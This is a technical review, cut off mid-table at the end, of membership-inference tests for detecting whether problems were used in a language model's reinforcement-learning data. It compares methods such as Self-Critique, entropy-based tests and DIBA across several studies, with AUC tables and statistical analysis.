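One of their datasets, SAT, consists of computer-generated logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a set of conditions. The researchers trained two seven-billion-parameter models on 500 puzzles, then ran the tests on 50 of those puzzles and 50 new ones. They estimated 95% intervals for the AUCs by redrawing the test puzzles at random 1,000 times:

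| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy-Noise | 0.77 (0.67 to 0.86) | 0.45 (0.33 to 0.56) |
| Recall | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.72) | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.74) |
| Entropy-Temp | 0.69 (0.58 to 0.78) | 0.61 (0.49 to 0.72) |

Entropy-Noise did better than every other test on the Qwen model, including Self-Critique, but no better than guessing on the DeepSeek model. The intervals for the two models don't overlap, so the choice of test puzzles is unlikely to explain the difference. The intervals were calculated by redrawing puzzles, so they don't include variation from using a different prefix or training the model again.

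Tao and colleagues explain that models react differently to an unrelated prefix. Some ignore it, while others become unstable or hallucinate, which shifts their entropy in ways that have little to do with membership. This is plausible, but they don't report measurements of these reactions. Recall's results also complicate the explanation, because Recall uses a non-member prefix too and its AUC was 0.62 on both models. The instability may therefore come from combining the prefix with entropy. For example, if Entropy-Noise has the model write a new answer after the prefix, a change in the answer's method or length would affect the score. Recall instead compares the probability of the same text with and without the prefix.

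The DeepSeek model reacted badly on some datasets, but not on problems from AIME 2025, where Entropy-Noise had an AUC of 0.69, the highest of the eight tests. However, with only 15 members and 15 non-members in that dataset, random guessing would give AUCs with a standard deviation of about 0.11. Of the eight AUCs for Entropy-Noise on the two main models, only the 0.77 is clearly above chance.

The test worked on one model and failed on another, which is a serious problem for an outside auditor. Researchers running an experiment can see whether the test worked because they know which examples are members. An auditor with a new model has only the scores, and would need some known members and non-members from that model's reinforcement learning to check whether the scores can identify members.

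### The cost in queries

Tao and colleagues count one pass through the model for perplexity or Min-K%, two for Recall, and typically about 50 generated answers for CDD. After RLVR, the counts for perplexity, Min-K% and Recall leave out generating the answer that these tests score. Tao and colleagues don't report how much compute Entropy-Temp or Entropy-Noise needs, which depends on the choices above.

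If Entropy-Temp uses as many samples as CDD, a benchmark of 1,000 problems requires 50,000 answers. Entropy-Temp might work with fewer samples, because each answer provides an entropy value at every token. Tao and colleagues consider CDD unreliable with only two samples. Calculating the entropy adds little computation to generating the answers.

Entropy-Noise requires one answer per problem if the score is the entropy after the prefix, so a benchmark of 1,000 problems requires 1,000 answers. Comparing answers with and without the prefix doubles this, unless the tester feeds the original answer back in and scores it, which takes less compute than generating a second answer. Averaging over ten prefixes could reduce the influence of any single one, but generating a new answer after each would bring the total to 10,000.

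## How does the Self-Critique method use entropy?

In Self-Critique, the main test by Tao and colleagues, the tester shows the model its own answer to a problem and asks for a different one. They expect reinforcement learning to leave the model dependent on the line of reasoning that earned rewards. On a member, the second answer should therefore use much the same reasoning as the first, while on a non-member the model should find it easier to switch to a different approach. The test had the highest average AUC on both of their main models (0.70 and 0.64), but two later studies that ran it got averages of 0.51 and 0.47.

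### From two answers to one score

The procedure has five steps:

1. Give the model the problem and generate a greedy answer.
2. Calculate the entropy of the next-token distribution at each token of that answer. Call this entropy sequence E₁.
3. Give the model the problem again, followed by its first answer and an instruction to produce a different one.
4. Generate a second greedy answer and calculate its entropy sequence, E₂.
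5. Calculate how similar E₁ and E₂ are. A high score suggests that the problem was in the reinforcement-learning data.

Suppose the problem asks for the cost of 12 pens that come in packs of three for 2 dollars. The model might first count four packs and multiply by 2. If asked for another solution, it could work out the price of one pen and multiply by 12, and its entropy would then probably be high at different points in the answer. If training had repeatedly rewarded it for counting packs, it might count packs again.

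In step 3, the model is told that the first answer "may or may not be correct" and instructed to give a different reasoning path or an alternative solution. Despite the test's name, the model isn't asked to criticise anything.

The method has to compute the entropies from the model's distribution before the decoding temperature is applied, because every entropy would otherwise be zero under greedy decoding.

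To compare the sequences, the tester adds zeros to the end of the shorter one until the lengths match, then calculates

score = [Σ E₁(t) E₂(t) / (√Σ E₁(t)² × √Σ E₂(t)²)] × (shorter length / longer length),

where t runs over the token positions and the lengths are those before padding. The part in square brackets is the cosine similarity. Entropies are never negative, so it lies between 0, when no position has entropy in both sequences, and 1, when one sequence is a multiple of the other.

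Here is an invented first answer of four tokens with two possible second answers of five tokens. The zero in brackets is padding:

| Token position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0 | (0) |
| Second answer, similar | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Second answer, different | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

For the similar answer, the only non-zero product is 1.2 × 1.0 = 1.2. The square roots are 1.204 for the first answer and 1.049 for the second, so the cosine is 1.2 / (1.204 × 1.049) = 0.950. The length ratio is 4/5, so the score is 0.950 × 0.8 = 0.760.

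For the different answer, the products add up to 0.12 and the second square root is 1.225, so the cosine is 0.081 and the score is 0.065. The model was most uncertain at the second token of its first answer. It was uncertain at the second token again in the similar answer, but at the first and fourth tokens in the different one.

Tao and colleagues multiply by the length ratio because they regard an answer's length as part of its way of reasoning. A second answer half as long as the first cannot score above 0.5, and the padding usually lowers the cosine as well. For example, if one answer has 100 tokens, the other has 200, and each has constant entropy, the cosine is 0.71 and the score is 0.35.

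The algorithm outputs only a score, so classifying an example as a member or non-member requires a threshold. For the F1 results, Tao and colleagues used the Youden threshold, which maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on examples whose membership is known. The scores of members and non-members overlap. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the two main models, pairing each of the 15 members from AIME 2025 with each of the 15 non-members gives 225 pairs, and the test ordered 161 of them correctly (an AUC of 0.716). In most of the other 64 pairs, the model's two answers had more similar entropy sequences for the non-member than for the member.

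### The cost of two answers

Self-Critique needs two generated answers per problem, while CDD typically needs about 50, but the difference in running time can be much smaller. When Zhang and colleagues timed the tests on a seven-billion-parameter model, Self-Critique took 2.22 seconds per problem, CDD took 4.29 and perplexity took 1.43. CDD took only about twice as long as Self-Critique, probably because a server can generate many samples of one prompt at the same time, while Self-Critique can't start its second answer until the first is complete.

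The second prompt also contains the whole first answer, so the problem and both answers must fit into the model's context window, the most text it can process at once. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, the other main model, has a window of 4,096 tokens. If its first answer has 3,000 tokens, fewer than 1,100 remain for the problem, the instruction and the second answer. Limiting answer length to avoid this changes the score, because two answers that both reach the limit have a length ratio of 1, even if they would otherwise differ in length.

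### Changing one part at a time

Tao and colleagues ran four ablations, experiments that remove or change part of a method to see how much it contributes.

The first experiment left the initial answer out of the second prompt, so the model saw only the problem and an instruction to use "a technique you'd typically avoid" or some other unconventional reasoning. The test's performance fell to nearly random guessing. The paper's explanation is that the initial answer serves as an anchor. Without it, the model may interpret the request in many ways, for both members and non-members, and the tester ends up comparing two arbitrary answers. The new prompt also asked for an unconventional answer rather than a different one, so some of the drop could come from that change in wording.

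The second ablation compared greedy decoding for both answers, greedy decoding for the first and sampling for the second, and sampling for both, at several temperatures. Greedy decoding for both worked best. The paper's explanation is that randomness would hide the narrowness that reinforcement learning produces. Min-kNN Distance does better at higher temperatures, but Self-Critique uses only one pair of answers, so a single unlucky draw in either can make them look unrelated.

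In the third, they calculated entropy from only the 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50 most probable tokens at each step. On AIME 2025, the AUC stayed between 0.702 and 0.716, a difference of three pairs out of 225. On Knights and Knaves, a set of puzzles about who is lying and who is telling the truth, it varied just as little.

The tokens outside the top three usually have little probability. In the distribution from earlier, with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the top three tokens contribute 0.122 of the 0.168 nats. The score probably also tolerates some error because it uses a cosine, which would not change if every entropy in an answer were too low by the same proportion. The approximation would distort the score only where the model spreads its probability very widely. With 100 equally likely tokens, the top three contribute 0.138 of the 4.605 nats, so a very uncertain step would look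 like a confident one.

The last ablation used five variations of the instruction. Across the original and the variations, the AUC ranged from 0.698 to 0.760 on AIME 2025 and from 0.627 to 0.702 on Knights and Knaves, with a standard deviation of about 0.025 on each. The test therefore doesn't depend on one particular phrase. But the variations are close paraphrases that make changes such as replacing "a possible answer" with "a tentative answer" or "different response" with "alternative response". All of them include the remark that the first answer may be wrong. The results don't show what would happen with a firmer instruction, such as one that names the method to avoid.

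### What a high score can mean

The points below are an analysis of the formula, not findings by Tao and colleagues.

The score ignores how high the entropy is. If the first answer has the entropy sequence (0, 1.2, 0.1, 0) and the second has (0, 0.12, 0.01, 0), the second answer's entropies are ten times lower, but the cosine is exactly 1. Self-Critique therefore compares where in the two answers the model is uncertain, which makes it closer to a consistency test than to a test for low entropy. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi and colleagues group it with CDD for a similar reason, as both look for unusually concentrated outputs.

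The cosine ignores the overall level of entropy, which helps because reinforcement learning lowers entropy on many unseen problems too. But two answers with nearly constant entropy then get a cosine near 1, whatever that entropy is. A model might be equally confident at every token of its answers to an easy problem it never trained on. If the two answers were also about the same length, the problem would look like one it had trained on.

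Real answers usually have a few uncertain tokens among many confident ones, and the uncertain ones dominate the cosine because it multiplies entropies together. Take two answers of 400 tokens, each with ten tokens at 1.5 nats and the rest at 0.05. Those ten account for 96% of the sum of squares, so the cosine depends mostly on how many of them fall at the same positions:

| Second answer compared with the first | Cosine |
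|---|---|
| All ten uncertain tokens at the same positions | 1.00 |
| Five at the same positions | 0.55 |
| None at the same positions | 0.10 |

The method compares entropies position by position, so a small shift can make a repeated answer look different. In the four-token example, suppose the second answer repeats the first with the same entropies, but begins with an extra word that the model predicts with certainty. Its entropy sequence is (0, 0, 1.2, 0.1, 0), and the score is 0.066, almost the same as for the different answer (0.065). A model that writes "Alternatively" and then repeats its original solution could therefore appear to have found a new one.

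In long answers, then, the score probably depends largely on how long the second answer keeps the same wording as the first. After they diverge, the uncertain tokens line up only by chance, unless the replacement text has the same number of tokens. This fits Zhou and Li's finding that reinforcement learning narrows answers most at the opening. It would also explain why sampling hurts, since a random early word can misalign the answers to a member. But models often begin by restating the problem, even one they haven't seen before, and a long shared restatement would raise the score of a non-member.

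Copying can also produce a high score. The second prompt contains the first answer, so the model can reproduce it, which gives a length ratio of 1. Seeing the text in the prompt should also make the model more certain of each token. If its uncertainty falls by the same proportion at every token, the score is still 1. If it falls to a constant 0.02 nats at all four tokens of the example, the score is 0.54. Copying therefore tends to raise the score, by an amount that depends on the remaining uncertainty.

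A model that doesn't follow the instruction would also tend to repeat its first solution, whether or not it trained on the problem, much as Zhou and Li saw in the Countdown game. Or the model might treat the remark about correctness as a request to check the answer and reply with one sentence confirming it. The length ratio would then be tiny, and a member would get a low score.

The ablations address only some of these possibilities. The paraphrases make it unlikely that the signal depends on one particular phrase, but a model that generally ignores requests for a different solution would ignore all six versions. The experiment without the first answer doesn't rule out copying, because removing that answer takes away both the anchor and the text the model could copy, and a drop would be expected under either explanation. If models copied more often on members, the test would still work,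 but not because the model had returned to a rewarded line of reasoning by itself. No ablation covers constant entropy, shifts in position or the length penalty, so it is unclear how much of the AUC comes from the lengths alone.

The experiments also do not show that entropy is needed when the test asks the model for a different answer. Tao and colleagues compared an entropy measure with an older one for random sampling and inserted text, but they report no such comparison for this test. The obvious alternative to entropy is the edit distance between the two answers, which would not collapse after one extra word because that word counts as a single edit. Edit distance also requires no token probabilities, so if it separated members from non-members equally well, outsiders could run the test on models that return only text.

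## Which signal best detects examples used in reinforcement learning?

No signal has consistently been the best so far. Self-Critique did best in the experiments by Tao and colleagues, but in two later evaluations it was close to guessing on most models, and the evaluators' own tests did best. Comparing a model with its version from before reinforcement learning has given AUCs of 0.71 to 0.84, but the tester needs that earlier version and some examples known to have been used in the training. When everything else stays the same, entropy does slightly better than log-probability, but the difference could be due to chance.

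### The RL-MIA benchmark

To compare tests, Tao and colleagues built a benchmark called RL-MIA by training their own models, adding known test questions ("members") to the reinforcement-learning data and holding back similar questions as non-members. For AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, they mixed 15 of each year's 30 questions into about 46,000 maths problems. These members made up less than a thousandth of the training data, and each appeared twice. The training sets for logic puzzles were much smaller, with 1,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles and 500 SAT puzzles. Each puzzle appeared three times, and the tests compare 50 of them with 50 new ones.

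Some models may have seen AIME 2024 in pretraining, so that set shows how well a test works despite earlier exposure. AIME 2025 came out too late for the models to have seen it in pretraining. A program generated the logic puzzles, so any sign that a model trained on them should come from reinforcement learning.

Shi and colleagues criticise RL-MIA for relying on a simple split to make members and non-members similar, and for not checking the non-members against the rest of the training data. If a held-out AIME 2024 question were also among the 46,000 maths problems, the model would have trained on it, but the benchmark would still count it as a non-member.

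The table shows each test's average AUC over the four sets:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Min-K% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Recall | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| CDD | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Entropy-Temp | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Entropy-Noise | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Self-Critique | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The three log-probability tests that don't disturb the model first were no better than guessing.

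### Changing only the measure

Self-Critique differs from the older tests in both its probe and its measure, so its lead doesn't show that entropy is the better signal. The other two entropy tests are more informative because each uses the same probe as an older test (CDD for Entropy-Temp, Recall for Entropy-Noise).

In the table, switching from edit distance to entropy raised the average AUC from 0.51 to 0.56 on the Qwen model and from 0.50 to 0.52 on the DeepSeek model. Switching from log-probability to entropy raised it from 0.59 to 0.62 on Qwen and from 0.54 to 0.55 on DeepSeek. These gains are small and depend heavily on the SAT puzzles. Without SAT, Entropy-Temp and CDD both average 0.52 on Qwen, and Entropy-Temp averages 0.48 on DeepSeek against 0.49 for CDD. The comparison between Entropy-Noise and Recall also depends on SAT, because Entropy-Noise was unstable on those puzzles.

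Tao and colleagues also ran the tests on three other models trained with verifiable rewards, and on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after preference training. In preference training, the reward reflects which answers people or other models prefer, so no program checks the answer. They used four algorithms on a dataset called UltraFeedback. PPO relies on a separate model that predicts the reward, DPO learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and TDPO and RTO assign credit to individual tokens. The first three rows below are averages, over two sets of problems for each of the first two models and over three training algorithms for the third:

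| Model and training | CDD | Entropy-Temp | Recall | Entropy-Noise | Self-Critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math, AIME | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, logic puzzles | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Knights and Knaves | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PPO | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
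| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TDPO | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RTO | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

After preference training, Recall beat Entropy-Noise by 0.05 to 0.07 in three of the four cases, so log-probability was usually a better measure than entropy for the same probe.

Counting every model, problem set and algorithm separately gives 19 comparisons for each pair of tests. Entropy-Temp beat CDD in 14 of them, with an average AUC of 0.55 against 0.50. If the two tests were equally good and the comparisons independent, Entropy-Temp would win 14 or more about 3% of the time. Several comparisons use the same puzzles or the same starting model, so the evidence is weaker than that. Entropy-Noise beat Recall in 10 of the 19, with average AUCs of 0.56 and 0.55.

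Entropy seems to detect examples used in reinforcement learning slightly better than edit distance to the greedy answer, which is no better than guessing here. Entropy is hardly better than log-probability, as expected when both tests score the model's own answers.

Self-Critique had an average AUC of 0.66 over the same 19 cases and the highest AUC of all eight tests in 17 of them. Asking the model for a different answer may therefore matter more than using entropy. This comparison is also imperfect, because Self-Critique measures how similar two entropy sequences are rather than how low the entropy is.

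### How much of this could be chance?

An AUC from 15 members and 15 non-members depends a lot on which questions happened to be in each group. The 225 pairs are not 225 separate pieces of evidence, because each member appears in 15 of them. A standard approximation for the variance of an AUC takes this into account. For an AUC of A, with m members and n non-members, it is

[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / mn,

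where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) estimates the chance that two random members both outrank the same non-member, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) estimates the chance that one member outranks two random non-members.

Self-Critique had an AUC of 0.72 on both AIME sets with the Qwen model. With 15 members and 15 non-members, the variance is (0.20 + 0.62 + 1.18) / 225 = 0.0089, so the standard error is about 0.09 and a 95% interval would run from roughly 0.54 to 0.90. On a logic set with 50 of each, an AUC of 0.67 has a standard error of about 0.05, which agrees with what Tao and colleagues found by resampling their SAT puzzles.

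Averaging over all four sets reduces the standard error to about 0.04, so Self-Critique's averages of 0.70 and 0.64 are clearly above chance. The gains from switching to entropy, which range from 0.01 to 0.05, are not clearly different from zero, because the standard error of a difference between two averages is about 0.06 if the two tests' errors are independent and about 0.04 if their correlation is 0.5. Self-Critique's lead over Entropy-Noise (0.08 and 0.09) is about one to two standard errors on each model.

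The largest improvement that Tao and colleagues report is a relative increase of 30% in AUC, from 0.57 with perplexity to 0.74 with Self-Critique, on Qwen2.5-7B-Math with 60 AIME questions in total. The standard error of the 0.74 is about 0.065.

Their most precise estimate comes from GSM8K. They trained a model with 500 million parameters and included 659 of the 1,319 test questions in its reinforcement-learning data, four times each. Self-Critique had an AUC of 0.59, with a standard error of 0.016.

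Tao and colleagues suspected that GSM8K's leakage into pretraining data hid the effect of reinforcement learning. They used perplexity to estimate each question's pretraining exposure and kept only the questions with the weakest signs of it. The AUC rose to 0.74 when they kept 30% of the questions and to 0.88 when they kept 10%, or about 130 questions. Random subsets of the same sizes gave AUCs of 0.49 and 0.54.

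The increase is too large to be chance, so Self-Critique can work well on some questions, at least for this small model. But lack of earlier exposure doesn't seem to be enough to explain this, because the test's AUCs were only 0.60 to 0.67 on the logic puzzles, which no model had seen before.

These standard errors account only for the choice of test questions. Retraining the model could also change the results, and a second research group has retrained it.

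### A second attempt with the same puzzles

Zhang and colleagues compared their own test, Min-kNN Distance, with Self-Critique and five older tests on eight models. They trained four of the models, following the RL-MIA recipe for Knights and Knaves and SAT. The other four were public releases with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For each public model, the members were 300 problems from its published reinforcement-learning data, and the non-members were 300 problems from five other sources, including AIME and the harder BeyondAIME.

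Over the eight models, Min-kNN Distance had an average AUC of 0.70 and Self-Critique had 0.51. Perplexity was second best with 0.60. The two groups' results on the logic puzzles should have been similar, since the published training settings are nearly identical. This table puts them side by side:

| Model and puzzles | Self-Critique, Tao and colleagues | Self-Critique, Zhang and colleagues | Min-kNN Distance, Zhang and colleagues |
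|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Knights and Knaves | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek, Knights and Knaves | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Qwen, SAT | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek, SAT | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.68 |

Self-Critique averages 0.66 over the four settings in the first study and 0.50 in the second. If the four differences were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.04, so a different choice of puzzles is unlikely to explain it.

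Other tests' results also differed between the two studies. For the DeepSeek model on SAT, perplexity's AUC fell from 0.64 in the first study to 0.44 in the second, while the AUC for Min-K%++ rose from 0.49 to 0.66. A fault in one group's version of Self-Critique would not have affected these tests, which suggests that the two groups' models gave different kinds of answers, or that the groups collected the answers differently.

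Several differences in design could have contributed:

- **Answer length.** Zhang and colleagues stopped every answer at 1,024 tokens. Tao and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens in training, or 3,072 for the DeepSeek model. A lower limit cuts off more answers, which weakens the length comparison in Self-Critique's score.
- **Sampling.** The second study used a temperature of 0.7 by default. It generally followed the first study's procedure for the older tests, but doesn't specify whether Self-Critique's answers were greedy. Sampling them would have lowered the AUC, according to the earlier ablation.
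- **Training runs.** Each group trained its own models, and reinforcement learning can take a different course each time, because the model learns from answers it happened to sample.
- **Implementation.** Because Self-Critique is sensitive to small shifts in position, a minor difference in prompt format could change its scores.

Running both versions of the test on the same trained model would show whether the models or the procedures were responsible.

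Self-Critique had some success in the second study. On maths problems from the reinforcement-learning data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its AUC was 0.75, close to the 0.80 for Min-kNN Distance, but it was only 0.47 on that model's programming problems. Self-Critique distinguished the prompts used to distil another model from other problems with an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for perplexity.

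The results for the released models are harder to interpret because members and non-members came from different collections. Perplexity had AUCs of 0.61 to 0.72 on these models, but only 0.44 to 0.59 on the logic puzzles, so the higher scores may reflect differences in difficulty or style rather than training. This problem affects Min-kNN Distance less. Its average AUC was 0.72 on the released models and 0.68 on the logic puzzles, where one generator produced both groups. On SAT with the Qwen model, however, its AUC of 0.57 is only about one standard error above guessing.

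### Three released models

Gwak and colleagues tested three public models trained with reinforcement learning: Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, LIMR and Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math. For each, they took 30 olympiad-level problems from its training data as members and 30 questions from AIME 2026 as non-members. They compared existing tests with LaRA, their own method based on hidden states. Each cell shows the AUC, followed by the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate:

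| Test | Eurus | LIMR | Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.68 / 0.23 | 0.73 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.07 |
| Self-Critique | 0.70 / 0.27 | 0.44 / 0.00 | 0.42 / 0.03 |
| LaRA | 0.63 / 0.19 | 0.80 / 0.46 | 0.54 / 0.04 |
| Self-Critique and LaRA combined | 0.73 / 0.31 | 0.47 / 0.04 | 0.50 / 0.08 |

With 30 non-members, a 5% false positive rate allows one false alarm. Under that limit, Self-Critique found eight of the 30 members for Eurus, none for LIMR and one for Olmo. Its AUCs of 0.44 and 0.42 are within about one standard error of 0.5, the value expected from guessing.

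LaRA's true positive rates appear to come from a slightly smaller sample, since they are multiples of 1/26 rather than 1/30. The comparison may therefore not use exactly the same problems for every test.

The AIME 2026 questions were also harder than the members. In the Eurus comparison, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model before reinforcement learning, five attempts at each problem. It solved eight of the 30 members at least once, but only one of the 30 non-members. In the LIMR comparison, it solved six members and no non-members. A test could therefore get an AUC above 0.5 just by separating easier problems from harder ones.

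Gwak and colleagues removed this difference by repeating the comparison with the RL-MIA logic puzzles, where members and non-members have the same source. They tested Eurus and LIMR after one and two passes of further training. Self-Critique's AUC was 0.58 to 0.66 for Eurus and 0.46 to 0.53 for LIMR, while LaRA's was 0.62 to 0.72 for Eurus and 0.78 to 0.82 for LIMR. At a 5% false positive rate, Self-Critique found 10% to 23% of the members for Eurus and at most 7% for LIMR.

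The gap between the two models remained after the control, so the difference in problem sources can't be the main reason. Self-Critique may depend on something about the model or its earlier training. An auditor who doesn't know which kind of model they are testing can't tell whether a low score is informative.

Even for Eurus, Self-Critique's results are not very stable. After further training on the original members, the main results give AUCs of 0.58 after one pass and 0.78 after two. A separate analysis of the same two checkpoints gives 0.68 and 0.70, with 95% intervals of about 0.52 to 0.83 and 0.55 to 0.85. The increase between passes could therefore be noise.

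Shi and colleagues evaluated existing tests without proposing one of their own, so they had less incentive than a test's developers to tune one test more carefully than its rivals. At a fixed false positive rate, Self-Critique detected 6% of the members in the OLMo 2 models' post-training data, CDD 7% and perplexity 31%. The Self-Critique figure covers only preference and RLVR data, so it is not exactly comparable with the other two. Perplexity may also have benefited from the models' earlier exposure to GSM8K, discussed above.

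### Comparing a model with its earlier version

All the tests so far use only the finished model, so the tester has to guess how it would have answered without training on the problem. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Divergence-in-Behavior Auditing (DIBA), which avoids some of this guesswork by comparing the finished model with the version from before reinforcement learning. The tester needs both models' token probabilities and a program that can check the answers.

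The tester samples eight answers to a problem from each model at a temperature of 0.5, then calculates five numbers:

1. The share of correct answers before reinforcement learning.
2. The share of correct answers afterwards.
3. The distance between the two models' token probabilities, measured on the finished model's answers.
4. The gain in log-probability of those answers from the earlier model to the finished one.
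5. The same gain divided by the answer's length after compression, which corrects for repetitive text.

The third number is based on r, a token's probability under the earlier model divided by its probability under the finished one. The distance for that token is r − log r − 1, which is zero if the probability hasn't changed and positive otherwise. If training raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, then r = 0.25 and the distance is 0.25 + 1.39 − 1 = 0.64. The tester averages the distance over all tokens and answers.

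A classifier combines the five numbers into one score. It must first be trained on examples known to be in or out of the training set, whereas the other tests don't strictly need such examples to rank problems.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters, using GRPO and DAPO, on competition problems from the test portion of the MATH dataset. Members and non-members both came from there. They compared DIBA with entropy and loss, which they calculated in two ways: on the written reference answer, and on the model's own answers with a correction for the earlier model. The table shows AUCs:

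| Test | 3B, GRPO | 3B, DAPO | 7B, GRPO | 7B, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, reference answer | 0.568 | 0.562 | 0.575 | 0.582 |
| Entropy, reference answer | 0.586 | 0.586 | 0.588 | 0.584 |
| Loss, own answers | 0.571 | 0.504 | 0.554 | 0.546 |
| Entropy, own answers | 0.553 | 0.606 | 0.533 | 0.645 |
| DIBA | 0.713 | 0.835 | 0.749 | 0.819 |

Another comparison of measures comes from a group that had no stake in entropy. On reference answers, entropy's AUC was higher than that of loss by 0.02 or less. On the model's own answers, it was about 0.10 higher after DAPO and 0.02 lower after GRPO. Entropy may therefore be the more useful measure for some training algorithms, but its highest AUC was still only 0.645. The comparison did not include Self-Critique or Min-kNN Distance, so it doesn't show how they compare with DIBA.

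Entropy without a probe is a weak signal even though the models went through their training problems 60 times, compared with two or three times in most of the RL-MIA experiments. Light exposure therefore can't be the only reason the signal is so weak.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, DIBA found between 7% and 15% of the members, while none of the entropy variants found more than about 1%. The study had only 508 problems in total, so a single false positive would exceed that rate. These figures are therefore the share of members that scored above every non-member, and a larger set of non-members could include some with higher scores.

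### What DIBA detects

The share of correct answers after training separated members from non-members better than the other four signals. But used alone, it found almost no members at the strictest threshold, because many non-members also had perfect scores. The distance between the two models' probabilities was the best single signal at that threshold. These results fit a small experiment by Dai and colleagues, in which RLVR widened the accuracy gap between members and non-members but log-probability tests still did no better than chance.

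DIBA's success depended on whether the model still had something to learn from a problem. Liu and colleagues sorted the problems into three groups and trained a separate classifier for each. For problems with a perfect average score both before and after training, DIBA's AUC was between 0.49 and 0.55. For problems the model solved neither before nor after training, it was between 0.53 and 0.69. For the rest, where the model's success was partial or changed, it was between 0.77 and 0.94.

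The near-chance result for problems with perfect scores is expected, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem it always solves, even over 60 passes. With the seven-billion-parameter model and GRPO, 191 of the 508 problems (38%) were in this group, and even a tester with both versions of the model could hardly do better than guess on them.

DIBA also makes mistakes on easy non-members. Training on other problems can improve the model's accuracy on these non-members, which looks like a sign of membership. In the runs tracked over time, DIBA was near chance at first and improved as the gap between training and held-out accuracy widened. It therefore works best on a model that has learned its training problems without becoming equally good at new ones.

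An outside auditor would rarely have examples known to be in the training data of the model under investigation, so Liu and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on one model works on another. It transferred fairly well between models of different sizes, but much less well between models trained with GRPO and DAPO, especially at strict thresholds. They also trained it on other collections of problems, but with only one substitute model, so those results are preliminary. A classifier trained on a case with a faint signal transferred well to one with a strong signal, but the reverse was less reliable.

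DIBA also works outside mathematics. Its AUC was about 0.70 on tasks that required following precise instructions or calling software tools correctly, and similar on geometry problems with images. Without access to token probabilities, its performance again depends on the training algorithm. When the researchers estimated the probabilities with substitute models, DIBA still performed clearly above chance using models trained with DAPO, but it detected less than 1% of members at the strictest threshold using models trained with GRPO.

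## When does low output entropy give the wrong answer?

An entropy test can flag a problem the model never trained on or miss one the model did train on. An AUC combines both kinds of error into one number, but they have different causes, and a tester can guard against some of those causes.

### Questions that every competent model answers alike

A capable model asked to solve 3x + 5 = 20 will almost certainly subtract 5, divide by 3 and answer 5, so its entropy will be low at nearly every token whether or not the equation was in its training data. The low-entropy questions in a benchmark may therefore just be the easiest or most formulaic ones.

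Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because it changes a model's general style. When Zhang and colleagues pooled the answers to all 300 prompts, the wording also became less varied over training, so answers to different problems were becoming more alike. Shared stock phrases lower the entropy on new problems as well as on training problems.

One safeguard is to compare the original question's entropy with that of new questions of the same form, for example 20 more equations with different numbers. If the model had seen none of the 21 and the original was no easier than the others, it would have the lowest entropy about 1 time in 21 (4.8%). The new questions also can't be too close to the original, because training on one problem can make the model's answers to its variants less varied. Paraphrasing the training problems, for instance, barely changed the results of Min-kNN Distance.

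### Exposure before reinforcement learning

Output entropy can also be low because the model saw the question in pretraining. This is a false alarm if the test is meant to detect reinforcement-learning data. In the GSM8K experiment by Tao and colleagues, the questions held back from reinforcement learning had probably been in pretraining too. This may be why Self-Critique's AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.88 when the experiment was limited to the tenth of the questions with the weakest signs of pretraining exposure. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern with Min-kNN Distance, which doesn't use entropy, so the effect isn't specific to entropy tests.

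However, both groups estimated pretraining exposure from perplexity, which can also be high because a question is difficult or oddly worded. Since a model learns little in reinforcement learning from questions it already solves every time, the filter may work partly by removing easy questions. To separate the effects of exposure and difficulty, researchers could write new questions, add a random half of them to a model's pretraining data, and then use a random half of the added questions and a random half of the rest in reinforcement learning.

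An auditor could apply the same filter without knowing any members, but would have to discard most of the benchmark. Keeping a tenth of the questions would leave about 130 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions and three from an AIME competition.

### Groups that differ before the model sees them

If members and non-members come from different sources, a test can have a high AUC without detecting any effect of training. Researchers can check for this with a blind baseline, a classifier built to separate the two groups without using the model under test.

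Dong and colleagues built three blind baselines for their study of audio models. The first used metadata such as duration and file size, the second used the words that accompany each recording, and the third used acoustic features such as pitch and loudness. The members came from each dataset's official training split and the non-members from its test split. This table compares the AUCs of the baselines with those of a combined membership test, which included Shannon entropy, on the model Audio Flamingo 3:

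| Dataset | Membership test | Metadata only | Words only | Acoustics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
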